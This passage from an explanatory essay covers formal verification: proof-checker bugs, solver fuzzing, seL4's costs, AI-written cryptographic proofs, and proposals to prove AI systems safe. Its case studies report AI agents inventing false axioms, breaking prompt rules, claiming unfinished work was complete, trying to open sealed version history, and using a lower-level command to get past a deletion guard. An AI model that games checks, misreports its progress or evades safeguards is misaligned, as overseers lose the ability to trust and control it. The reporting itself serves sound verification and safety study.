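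A finished proof is a fixed text, so its validity does not change after it is checked. A model can behave well in a test and differently in use, especially if it has what researchers call evaluation awareness, the recognition that it may be in a test. Even a perfect score on a behavioural test would therefore be evidence only about the situations tested, whereas a proof accepted by a perfect checker would establish its theorem for every input.

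### Using several checkers

After the Collatz case Lean's developers maintained that a second checker still works as a defence, provided that both are up to date. The current nanoda does reject Kumar's proof. But *Lean4Lean*, which *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents as a checker written in Lean so that people can verify it, had the same bug as the official checker, because its code for these types was a port of the official code. (The effort to verify it had earlier exposed a different soundness bug.)

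For one of the August bugs, the results were reversed. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so it must prevent anyone from extracting data that would tell two proofs apart. If one proof yielded 0 and another yielded 1, their equality would imply that 0 = 1. The official checker skipped this restriction when it could not determine whether a value was a proof. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, but Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean would not have. Anyone who used only nanoda or only Lean4Lean as a second checker would have been exposed to one of the two bugs.

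The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on a shared collection of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, nine of which accepted at least one invalid proof. Many entries are experiments, though, and the official checker and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. There are also fewer than 36 independent checkers, because several programs, including kefir and pestka, appear in more than one version, and the Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes another entry that began as a copy of nanoda.

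Some of the invalid proofs test for mistakes that earlier checkers made, so that new checkers do not repeat them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* concerns the rule for computing functions step by step on whole numbers. A checker should work out this rule independently and compare the result with the rule in the file, but nanoda once compared the file's rule with itself. The test supplies a wrong rule that conflicts with the checker's built-in arithmetic, and this conflict allows a proof of False.

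Separate programs also help with faults in the software a checker depends on. The overflowing reference count didn't affect nanoda, which doesn't use Lean's runtime, and a checker that doesn't use GMP will catch errors that come from GMP.

### Fuzzing verification tools

Dafny and Verus rely on an automatic solver, usually Z3, instead of a small checker. They translate the program and its specification into logical formulas, and the solver must then establish that no counterexample exists. A bug in the translation or the solver can let a wrong program pass.

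Fuzzing can find such bugs if the tester has another way to know the right answer. Donaldson describes a technique called semantic fusion, which combines two formulas whose answers are known. For example, "x > 0 and x > 1" has a solution, and so does "y < 0 and y < 1". The tester introduces z = x + y, then replaces some occurrences of x with z − y and some of y with z − x. The combined formula looks very different but must still have a solution, because any x and y that worked before still work when z is their sum. A solver that reports no solution has a soundness bug.

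Widely used tools need this testing. Tests with Csmith, the generator that exposed errors in C compilers, found 50 bugs in Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs. Frama-C also revealed that Csmith had generated programs with undefined behaviour, which it was never supposed to do. Donaldson and colleagues also tested the commercial tools that hardware companies use to check that two versions of a design are equivalent. Their fuzzer gives such a tool a complicated design that is equivalent to a trivial one. If the tool wrongly reports that the two differ, its counterexample often contains an incorrect value for what the complicated design computes. The researchers then ask the tool to prove that the design computes that value, and sometimes the tool proves this false claim.

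### Verified checkers for untrusted solvers

Even after fuzzing, users still have to trust the solver. Philipp instead makes the solver output evidence that a verified program can check. If the solver reports that a formula has a solution, it can output one for anyone to test. But a report that no solution exists can't be checked this way unless the solver also outputs a certificate, a list of small steps leading to a contradiction.

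The conditions "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y" cannot all hold, whether x and y are true or false. A certificate can prove this in two steps. The first derives x from the first two conditions, because if x were false, y would have to be both true and false. The second derives a contradiction from the other two, because if x is true, y again has to be both true and false. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker never has to search and can be small enough to verify.

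In Philipp's project, AI agents (mostly Claude Opus 5.5) wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed them. For most kinds of certificate, they built two checkers, one generated from a verified definition in Isabelle and one written in Rust and verified with Verus. Because Verus relies on z3, the project also certified the answers that z3 gave while verifying these checkers. All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed. The packages were the project's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result does not show how well the method would work on other people's code.

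The project found soundness defects in three other proof checkers and five solvers. One checker, drat-trim, followed a programming convention that treats numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so it read −010 as −8. Given a formula requiring variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, it treated these requirements as contradictory and accepted a proof that no solution existed. The solver Sundance ignored commands that cancel earlier assumptions and produced a proof about the wrong problem. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid for that problem.

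The project's own tools also had errors. To confirm that Verus's queries to z3 had the intended meaning, the agents wrote a formal definition of part of Verus's internal language and a validator based on it. The definition went through six reviews before Philipp froze it, and it failed four of them, although the validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, an agent constructed a symbol that the validator and the certificate checker split into different pieces, so the system marked a false result as both validated and certified.

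Philipp then tested the system with planted faults. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary code that enforced the project's rules had six gaps. In some cases an agent could alter a protected specification or hide an unproved assumption. One modified checker passed verification but could still print that it had verified a proof it had rejected, because the part that prints the verdict was trusted without being verified. Philipp closed these gaps, but the guards still run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent could in principle disable them. When a guard blocked one agent from deleting a leftover file branch, the agent tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover, but another safeguard stopped it.

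The system's correctness still depends on Isabelle's proof checker, several compilers, and the part of Verus that first translates the Rust code. Philipp knows of three bugs in that translator, each of which lets an ordinary program pass with a false postcondition. z3 answers the resulting query correctly, so certifying its answer does not catch these bugs. People must also review about 2,500 lines of Isabelle specifications and a similar amount that restates them for Verus. The reviewing agents worked separately from the ones that wrote the code, but almost all of them were the same model, so they could share a misreading of a specification. Philipp suggests using a second family of models for one member of each pair.

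## How much work verification took, and what AI has changed

Philipp's agents wrote proofs that would once have needed a team of specialists. The expense of such teams has long been the main obstacle to verification. The seL4 project published a detailed breakdown of its costs. Its kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, and the project took about 25 person-years of work. The group thought it could do the same again in under ten.

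### Where the person-years went

Klein and colleagues divide the work on the kernel and its first proof as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and Haskell prototype, with documentation and testing | 2 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and a formal model of C | 9 |
| Abstract and detailed specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the detailed specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
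| Proof that the C code refines the detailed specification | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Sources give different totals mostly because they count different work. The two proofs took 11 person-years. Adding the specifications and tools brings the total to about 20, and adding the kernel itself brings it to 22.7. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that the figure of 25 also includes exploratory work and models that the team never used in the proof. He attributes about 12 of the 25 to verifying the kernel and most of the rest to tools.

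Klein and colleagues expected that repeating the proof with the same team, and with its tools already built, would take 6 person-years, or 8 including writing the kernel. Those 8 person-years are twice the 4 that a standard formula predicts for writing a kernel of this size with no proof. The original project actually took nearly six times as much work as the formula predicts for ordinary development. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts that ratio at about five.

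Costs per line of code are even easier to misread. The 2014 paper gives $362 a line for all 22.7 person-years, while Klein gives a little under $350 for only 12. The figures are close because Klein's implies a cost of more than $200,000 per person-year, and the 2014 paper's implies about $140,000. Both papers compare their figure with $1,000 a line, a rule of thumb for a demanding security certification that requires proofs about a system's design but not its code. The 2009 paper printed $10,000, which the team later called a typo. Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since certification involves more than verification.

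Most of the proof effort went into invariants, which are statements that must remain true whatever the kernel does. The team proved more than 150 of them, and they took up 80% of the work on the first of the two proofs. An invariant takes a lot of work to prove because every operation in the kernel could break it. If one part of the code keeps threads in a linked list, the team has to show that no other part damages the list.

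Invariants also let the kernel take shortcuts safely. Before it reuses a block of memory, for example, it must check that nothing still refers to that block. It does this by looking for descendants of the block's access right in a family tree of such rights, rather than searching all of memory. If there are none, a chain of invariants guarantees that no harmful reference remains.

### Designing a kernel for proof

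The team made the proof manageable by leaving out device drivers and support for multiple processor cores, and by organising the remaining code to suit the proof.

Most calls to the kernel have two phases. The first checks the arguments and the caller's permissions without changing anything, and the second carries out the request and cannot fail. The kernel therefore never has to undo a half-finished operation, and the team never had to prove that it does so correctly. During a long operation, the kernel checks for waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points, so the proof can ignore interrupts everywhere else. If an interrupt is waiting, the kernel leaves the operation, handles the interrupt, and then restarts the operation from the argument and permission checks.

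The programmers also gave up some features of C, including `goto`, calls through function pointers, and taking the address of a local variable. For data packed into individual bits, they wrote a small tool that generates both the C code and its proof. Prototyping in Haskell also helped prevent mistakes. New programmers who experimented directly in C often broke invariants by accident, because they could change any part of the kernel's state without noticing. In Haskell, they had to write such changes out explicitly. Klein and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but they are confident that the prototype saved more work than it took, and they recommend the method even for projects without a planned proof.

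Verification slowed the kernel only slightly. In 2014 the team's best unverified fast path took 188 processor cycles per message, compared with 227 for the verified one. The team could have verified the faster version too, but chose not to because engineers keep adjusting the fast path for new processors, and each round of proof yields a smaller gain.

The omissions have lasted longer than the team may have expected. The 2009 paper described leaving the start-up code, assembly code and cache management unverified as a choice about limited resources, and cited research showing that similar code could be verified. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) still lists the start-up code as unverified, the caches as modelled only abstractly, and verification for several cores as in progress.

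### Four years of revision

According to the project's records, the team designed the kernel and proved it correct between April 2005 and July 2009, after a pilot project. The team revised the specification, the prototype and eventually the C code throughout that period, so the specification was not finished before the proof work began.

The kernel developers first wrote a limited version in Haskell, with no interrupts and a single address space, while the proof specialists built their tools. The specialists began writing the abstract specification only once this prototype was stable, according to the team's slides, NICTA's *3 Years After L4 Verified* (2010). They then proved that the limited kernel met the specification. Meanwhile the developers completed the design and wrote the C code. The first version of the code took three weeks because most of the decisions had already been made. Finally,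 the specialists extended the first proof to the full kernel and did the second proof, about the C code.

In that last stage, the proof about the C code still led to 78 changes in the two specifications. The team made 44 of them to make the proof easier. The other 34 added limits that the C code imposed and that users needed to know about, such as the largest number the kernel can use to label an address space.

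The seL4 team also began with years of experience of how similar kernels behave in use. seL4 belongs to a family of kernels called L4, and by the team's account one of its predecessors was running in billions of devices. The proof removed errors from a new implementation of a fairly mature idea, so we can't tell from seL4's record how well the same method would work on a kind of system nobody had used before.

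### The cost of later proofs and changes

A finished proof can make the next one much less work. The team took only 7.4 person-months to prove integrity, the property that a program cannot alter data without permission. Integrity can be stated as a Hoare triple, so the refinement proof carries it from the abstract specification down to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving it directly about the code would have taken about ten times as long.

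Proving confidentiality for seL4, the property that a program cannot learn what it has no permission to read, took 40.7 person-months. Refinement doesn't automatically preserve this property. If a specification allows an operation to return either 0 or 1, code that returns one bit of a secret key meets the specification but leaks the key. seL4's abstract specification left such choices open. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing them and repairing the existing proofs, 1.8 changing the scheduler, and 20.4 on the confidentiality proofs.

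Changes to the kernel also varied widely in cost. The most expensive ones affected invariants on which many other proofs relied.

| Change | Time to write | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing ones | 1 day | under a week |
| Fast path for messages | not given | 5 person-months |
| Object creation that interrupts can pause | not given | about 9 person-months |
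| Single-use rights to reply to a message | not given | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

Adding the single-use reply rights changed less than 5% of the code. But the kernel creates and deletes these rights while delivering messages, and the existing proofs had assumed that creation and deletion happened only under careful restrictions. Some of the statements the team now needed to prove turned out to be false, so it had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

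*Improving Interrupt Response Time in a Verifiable Protected Microkernel* (Blackham, Shi and Heiser, 2012) describes a change to how a kernel creates objects. A program could ask the kernel to create a large batch of objects, and an urgent interrupt might have to wait several milliseconds for it to finish. The old code marked a whole region of memory as allocated and then prepared the objects one after another. The new code allocates and prepares one object at a time, checking for interrupts before starting the next. A pause can now leave part of the region free, which broke the invariant that a free region of 2ⁿ bytes always starts at a multiple of 2ⁿ. Re-verification took about nine person-months. The paper advises other designers not to break invariants unless they have to.

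Proof engineers find it hard to predict how much work verification will take. On a seL4 mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) called this "a bit of a black art" and compared it to estimating the cost of any software project. He thought the team could keep the proofs up to date, though with significant work. Anyone who wanted a new verified feature outside the team's plans, he said, would have to pay for it. The proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines by 2017. seL4 slides describe a later change, support for systems that mix urgent and less urgent tasks, as "large" and "invasive", and the team has had to maintain proofs for versions of the kernel with and without it.

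### CryptoProver

By 2026 AI agents could write proofs of comparable difficulty in hours. One of the best-documented examples is curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that the messaging app Signal uses. Three people had verified it in about five months of focused work. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) removed the proofs and intermediate specifications from its main modules and had their system, CryptoProver, write new ones. Using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver finished in 11.4 hours for $466.99, without changing any of the code that runs.

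The system started with a good deal of human work. People had written the contracts (the preconditions and postconditions of the library's public functions) and the definitions those contracts use. They also supplied a trusted collection of arithmetic facts with 48 axioms, divided the task into parts, and chose the order in which to prove them. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing 11.4 hours directly with five months, partly because the five months are calendar time, not hours worked. They also tuned the system on the library.

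Because the contracts were fixed, CryptoProver could write the intermediate specifications without weakening the final result. Verus checks each function against the specifications of the functions it calls. If an intermediate specification is too weak, the proof of a function that relies on it will fail, and if it is too strong, the function it describes won't satisfy it. This protection disappears if an agent can assume a statement without proving it, as an early version of the system did.

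#### What the audit found

The early version of the agent had 1,178 proofs to complete. After 52.2 hours of running time and $1,452 in fees, it reported that it had closed 97.1% of the library's proof obligations. The researchers then audited the whole library by hand and found that eleven of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false. Another five proofs passed on their own but broke proofs in other modules.

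One invented axiom concerned a function that compresses a point on a curve into a string of bytes. Under this axiom, any string of bytes is the correct compression of any point. An agent can then "prove" that the function is right no matter what it returns, and that any two strings of bytes are equal, since both equal the compression of the same point.

When started afresh, the model was able to find and prove correct versions of all eleven properties, at a cost of $45. The researchers traced the inventions to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its growing record of the task.

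Sun and colleagues gave the agent in an early version of CryptoProver three rules: it must not change the specification it was proving, add axioms, or break other modules. Software enforced the first rule, and the agent followed it through all 451 rounds. The other two were only instructions in the prompt, and the agent broke both. The final version therefore has eight automatic checks that compare the files before and after each round, rather than relying on the agent's reports of its progress. Sun and colleagues note that these checks stop only the kinds of cheating they were designed for.

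To see how much the system contributed, the researchers gave the same model the same task without the checks and other support. It stopped after 7.4 hours, at a cost of $1,117, and reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained. It had also tried 38 times to look through the project's version history, failing each time because the researchers had sealed it off.

### Other AI-written proofs

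CryptoProver also verified ChaCha20, a widely used encryption method, in a Rust library that had no earlier proof. After people had written and checked a formal version of the public standard, the verification took 15 minutes and cost $4.14. The ten agents that built lean-zip, the compression library, took about two months, but they had to write the program as well as its proofs.

Microsoft has applied the approach to a larger body of code. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified 16,700 lines of Rust in and around SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library. Agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof. At the project's start, before using AI, the team took about six months to verify one part of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to formalise, write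 and verify a whole new algorithm. The team declines to calculate a productivity gain from this comparison because its other tools also improved greatly over the same period.

Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, perhaps a hundredth of the figure for seL4. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the seL4 figure includes salaries and nine person-years of work on tools, while Microsoft's appears to cover only the use of the models. The Rust code is also easier to reason about. Rust's rules on memory allow the team's translator, Aeneas, to turn a program into Lean functions without pointers, whereas many of the seL4 invariants were about pointers. Even so, accounting alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large, and the cost is still falling. On seven hard proofs, Claude Opus 5 was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and cost about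 40% as much.

These proofs found real errors. One was in an implementation of FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on secret keys. A function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they match and 0 if they don't. It combines all the differences into one number, subtracts 1, drops the last 8 binary digits when it should drop 16, and keeps the next 8. A combined difference of 1 correctly gives 0, but 257 gives 1. The result could then depend on a secret that the function is supposed to protect.

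### The costs that remain

Searching for a proof now takes little work once someone has fixed the statement to prove. In the effort reported for seL4, that search would account for most of the 11 person-years spent on the two proofs and perhaps some of the nine spent on tools.

People still have to decide what to prove. Cryptography is a favourable case because public standards already define most algorithms in detail, whereas a company that wants to verify its payroll software has no such standard to copy. Microsoft's formal specifications come to about 2,800 lines, which the team tried to match line by line to about 25,700 lines of published text. AI agents helped write the specifications, but experts designed and reviewed them.

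Review has become more important because, as Ho and colleagues report, models still try to cheat by making unsound assumptions or weakening goals. Their agents need a person's approval to edit specifications, axioms or the program during a proof, and people read the main theorem statements before the agents start proving them. This reading is slow, and one pass may not be enough, as Philipp's project showed.

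Keeping proofs current may also take less work now, but the evidence for this is weaker. Microsoft's agents repair proofs when the code or the tools change, which used to be tedious work for specialists. But Sun and colleagues regard the maintenance of AI-written proofs as an open question. In a related experiment, their agent's proofs were shorter than the human ones and left more to the automatic solver. For one multiplication routine, the human proof used many small steps so that a failure would show which step was wrong. The agent's proof relied on a few large queries. If a later change makes one of them fail, the solver may run out of resources without showing why. Nobody has yet maintained a large AI-written proof for as long as the seL4 team has maintained its human-written one.

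Teams that no longer write proofs by hand could also miss errors in their specifications that the work used to expose. The seL4 specifications took only seven person-months to write, but the people who then spent years on the proofs kept finding errors in them. An AI agent can find such errors too. During its main run, CryptoProver corrected one of its own intermediate specifications after a counterexample showed that it was false. But when the fault is in a contract that people wrote, the system stops and reports it, because someone who knows what the library is for has to decide whether to change the contract or the code.

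## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

In the projects described so far, AI agents wrote proofs about other programs. Some researchers want proofs about the AI systems themselves. They think developers should deploy a powerful system only with a proof that it is safe. The history of verified software helps show what such a proof would need and which parts nobody yet knows how to supply.

### World model, specification and verifier

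*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

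A simplified drone shows how these work together. Suppose that every second the drone's controller halves its distance from a planned path, and then the wind pushes it at most one metre further away. The specification requires the drone to stay within two metres of the path. If it is within two metres now, then a second later it is within 2/2 + 1 = 2 metres. So a drone that starts within the limit stays within it, however long it flies, and nobody has to simulate the flight to check this. The controller could even be a neural network, provided someone can prove that it always halves the distance.

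The limit on the wind is part of the world model. Without a world model, a proof can cover only a system's outputs, not their consequences. Such a proof could show that a chatbot never prints a certain word, but not that its advice never injures anyone.

Because the world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including that uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a system proved to meet its specification should do so with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the drone, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each second of a gust stronger than the model allows. The guarantee is then 99.6% for an hour's flight, but only about 2 in 100 trillion for a year of continuous flight. The real risk could be much smaller, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a failure, but the proof could not show that.

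Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component. World models range from a simulator that nobody can interpret to a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a group of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want in any context. For strong guarantees, they require a verifier that at least measures how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered, which rules out ordinary testing and fuzzing.

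### The "only path" argument

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In their plan, powerful computers would not run any program without a proof that it obeyed agreed rules. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would also need a proof of safety to operate. The plan would let AI write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

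Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Training a network would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would then extract these as ordinary code. They concede that an AI might have to reach AGI before it could turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore also hope to use a separate AI that examines the network from outside.

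"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" starts its argument from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Since computers have a finite number of states, it concludes that if no proof exists that a computer system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a hostile AGI may find it.

This is correct, but a system isn't unsafe merely because nobody has found a proof of its safety. For a finite system, checking every state is a proof, but a device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A safe system may therefore have no proof that anyone could ever find or store. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without an explicit proof, but they reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate.

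They also write that even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving a false theorem. That is true of logic, but in 2026 AI models found several ways to make Lean's proof checker accept false theorems. The argument also assumes that the agreed rules express what people need and that the hardware behaves like its mathematical model, and both kinds of assumption have failed in verified systems.

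### Which of seL4's advantages carry over

Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 as an example of software that people have already verified, though with "gargantuan effort". That effort is now much less of an obstacle, since AI can do most of the proving. But the seL4 team also had a fairly short specification, code designed to make proofs manageable, and a processor whose behaviour its manufacturer had documented.

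Nobody has a comparable specification for an AI system that acts in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it and what happens next. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of user complaints, may track harm well until a system is optimised to reduce complaints, which it might do by discouraging people from complaining.

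Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. Engineers can state how far a car must stay from a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly which images show one. This helps with driving, where the main dangers are physical and fairly well understood, but it helps less with a general assistant, because people use it for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

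Unlike seL4, large networks also aren't designed for proof. Ordinary training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and doesn't favour networks that are easy to verify. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library for Python, calls the numbers inside a model "completely intractable to reason about". He also warns against analyses that treat them as exact real numbers. Computers round them, so a proof about real numbers may not apply to the network that runs. Bentley's proof of binary search had much the same weakness, because it ignored the limit on the size of a computer's integers.

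Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing the network with ordinary code, which would avoid this. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, companies will keep using networks for those tasks, and the proofs will cover only the rest.

A model of the environment may be the hardest part to supply. The seL4 proof relied on a description of the processor that left out row-hammer attacks and mistakes in handling the cache. A general AI system deals with people, markets and other software, for which no comparable description exists. Using the system also changes how they behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of motorists who get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively around them, which would undermine any safety estimate based on their earlier behaviour.

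Because people are hard to predict, the paper suggests listing a range of things they might do and proving the system safe for all of them. This is sound, but the wider the range, the less anyone can prove. If the range includes everything a user could do after reading a recipe, no proof can show that the recipe is harmless.

### Whether a world model helps

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels, with a gap between each and the next: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality. A proof of functional correctness closes the gap between specification and implementation. IronFleet's missing rule about repeated requests was in the gap between properties and specification, and seL4's cache flaw was in the gap between implementation and reality. Verified software thus continued to fail mostly in the two gaps its main proofs did not cover, and both are much wider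 for AI.

He argues that a world model only moves the last gap, because developers must now convince everyone that the model matches the world. He would rather they worked out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The seL4 record partly supports this reply, since security reviewers can use the team's written assumptions to see where to look for attacks. But writing down an assumption doesn't make it true, and people can't write down one they haven't noticed, as happened with WPA2.

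A system can check some assumptions while it runs. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether conditions still match the model, and a simpler backup system takes over if they don't. The drone could land if it measured a strong gust. Monitoring works for assumptions that someone has listed, that sensors can measure, and that fail slowly enough for the backup to act.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would have to predict the world well, so world models accurate enough for a safety proof must be possible. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, but a proof of safety has to cover everything the system might do. The argument also doesn't show that people could understand the AI's model, or would have it before the dangerous AI existed.

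Critics of these proposals add that engineers have no such proofs for today's drones or self-driving cars, although the proofs would be very valuable. Formal tools can show that a spacecraft's landing software is free of certain bugs, but not that the spacecraft will land safely. Even with a perfect theory of physics, the prover would need detailed data on the initial state of, for example, a human body. AI powerful enough to supply the missing science might itself be the danger the proofs were meant to prevent. An earlier survey, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

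Supporters answer that engineers build safe bridges without simulating every atom, by following design rules based on tested models. A proof assistant could check that a new bridge follows those rules. Supporters add that a general fact, such as the conservation of energy, is often enough to prove limits on what a system can do far into the future. The drone proof works this way. But bridge-builders have centuries of experience, including many collapses, and no comparable rules exist for the effects of a general AI system. Even with such rules, proving that a design follows them would not prove that the rules are adequate.

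Whether DNA synthesis could be proved safe depends on the exact claim. Tegmark and Omohundro write that AI would not synthesise biochemical designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds says that proving this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a narrower goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list, engineers could specify and verify a check for them with existing methods, but the proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

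### Software, networks and alignment

People who talk about proving AI safe may mean verifying the software around a model, a narrow property of the network, or alignment itself. Evidence that one of these is feasible is only weak evidence that the others are.

The software around a model includes the code that controls who can use it, which files it can open, and which machines it can reach. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest chips that run only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Such controls share most of seL4's advantages, because programmers can write the code with verification in mind and describe its job fairly briefly. The history of verified software therefore applies to them almost directly, including its mistaken specifications. A rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which Tegmark and Omohundro think is "quite easy" to specify, may not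 prevent impersonation. In the attack on Needham–Schroeder, Mallory had valid credentials of his own and used them to impersonate someone else.

Verified access controls can stop an AI agent from deleting a file whatever the agent is trying to do, but they don't stop it from doing harm through actions it is permitted to take, such as sending a fraudulent email when it has permission to send email. Proving that a program resists attack is also much easier than proving that it can't attack other systems, since the second proof would have to account for unknown bugs in every system the program might contact.

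A typical narrow property of a network is stability under small changes. Given an image x and a small number ε, the network must give the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from x's by at most ε. This property is easy to specify because it only compares the network's labels with each other, so nobody has to define what a stop sign looks like. For the same reason, a network can satisfy it while mislabeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

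Verification tools exploit the simple structure of many networks. In a common type, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The neurons divide the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the whole network is a linear function. An exact tool works through the regions, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A faster method, bound propagation, passes ranges of values through the network one layer at a time. It never certifies a false property, but its ranges can be too wide. For example, if two neurons both output x and a third subtracts one output from the other, the result is always zero. If x lies between 0.5 and 1, the simplest form of the method treats the two copies as independent and gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for the result.

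Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, tested bound propagation on a tiny network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified this for a box covering 49% of that square but not for one covering 64%. For the whole square, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. This reflects the limits of the method more than the difficulty of the problem. An exact check would be easy, because the 32 neurons correspond to at most 32 straight lines, which cut the square into at most 529 regions. The network was also only 95% accurate, so the property may have been false in places.

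Agarwal thinks exact verification tools are practical for networks of moderate size, such as those in embedded controllers. Hatfield-Dodds thinks even a model with a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle.

Even if the tools could handle the largest models, proving stability would fall far short of proving alignment. A network can respond consistently to small changes in its input and still pursue a goal its developers did not intend. A proof of alignment would need a specification of what developers and users intend in every situation the system might face, and a world model that covers those situations.

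### Agarwal's impossibility result

Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned can be sound, complete, and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the system's size.

Part of the argument is that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. Exact verification of the networks described above is NP-complete, so no method solves every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out even a slow procedure that decides, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of this kind. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited memory and precision, so only the NP-completeness result applies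 to them.

Both are worst-case results, so they show only that every procedure will fail or be slow on some systems. Agarwal also goes too far in extending the NP-completeness result to any non-trivial property. For example, "the output is positive when every input is zero" is a non-trivial property, because it is true of some networks and false of others, but running the network once is enough to check it.

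The other part of the argument, that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete, has a more serious flaw. The proof applies only to procedures that get all their information about a system by running it, whereas verification examines the code. The problem is real for behavioural tests, because a tractable procedure can test only a limited number of inputs, and a misaligned system might behave like an aligned one on all of them.

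In Agarwal's example, a system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Testing the input 0.05 separates a system with θ = 0.04, which outputs 1, from one with θ = 0.06, which outputs 0, although Agarwal claims that no finite set of tests can. A procedure that can read θ doesn't need the test, because it can compare θ with 0.05 directly. Agarwal's argument works only if all the tests avoid the interval between 0.04 and 0.06, or if someone chooses the boundary after seeing the tests. But the boundary is part of the specification, so the tester knows it from the start.

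The overall conclusion still holds if P ≠ NP, because the first part is then enough to establish it. But it matters less for verification than the paper's title suggests. Rice's theorem also implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly, yet people have proved many sorting programs correct. They write the program and the proof together and change whatever they can't prove, rather than starting with an arbitrary program.

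A proof checker that accepts only programs with valid proofs is sound and fast. It is incomplete because it rejects correct programs that lack a proof, but developers can rewrite those programs. Agarwal's definition of completeness obscures this option because it combines accepting every good system with covering every input. The seL4 proof covers every input to one kernel, whether or not the same method would work on another. Agarwal does allow for partial guarantees, such as slow exact proofs for small networks, proofs over a limited range of inputs, and statistical estimates.

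The result therefore counts against a plan to certify arbitrary trained networks. It does not rule out building a capable AI system in a form that allows a proof. Whether anyone can do so is an engineering question, and the missing specification would remain a problem even if P equaled NP.

### Safeguarded AI

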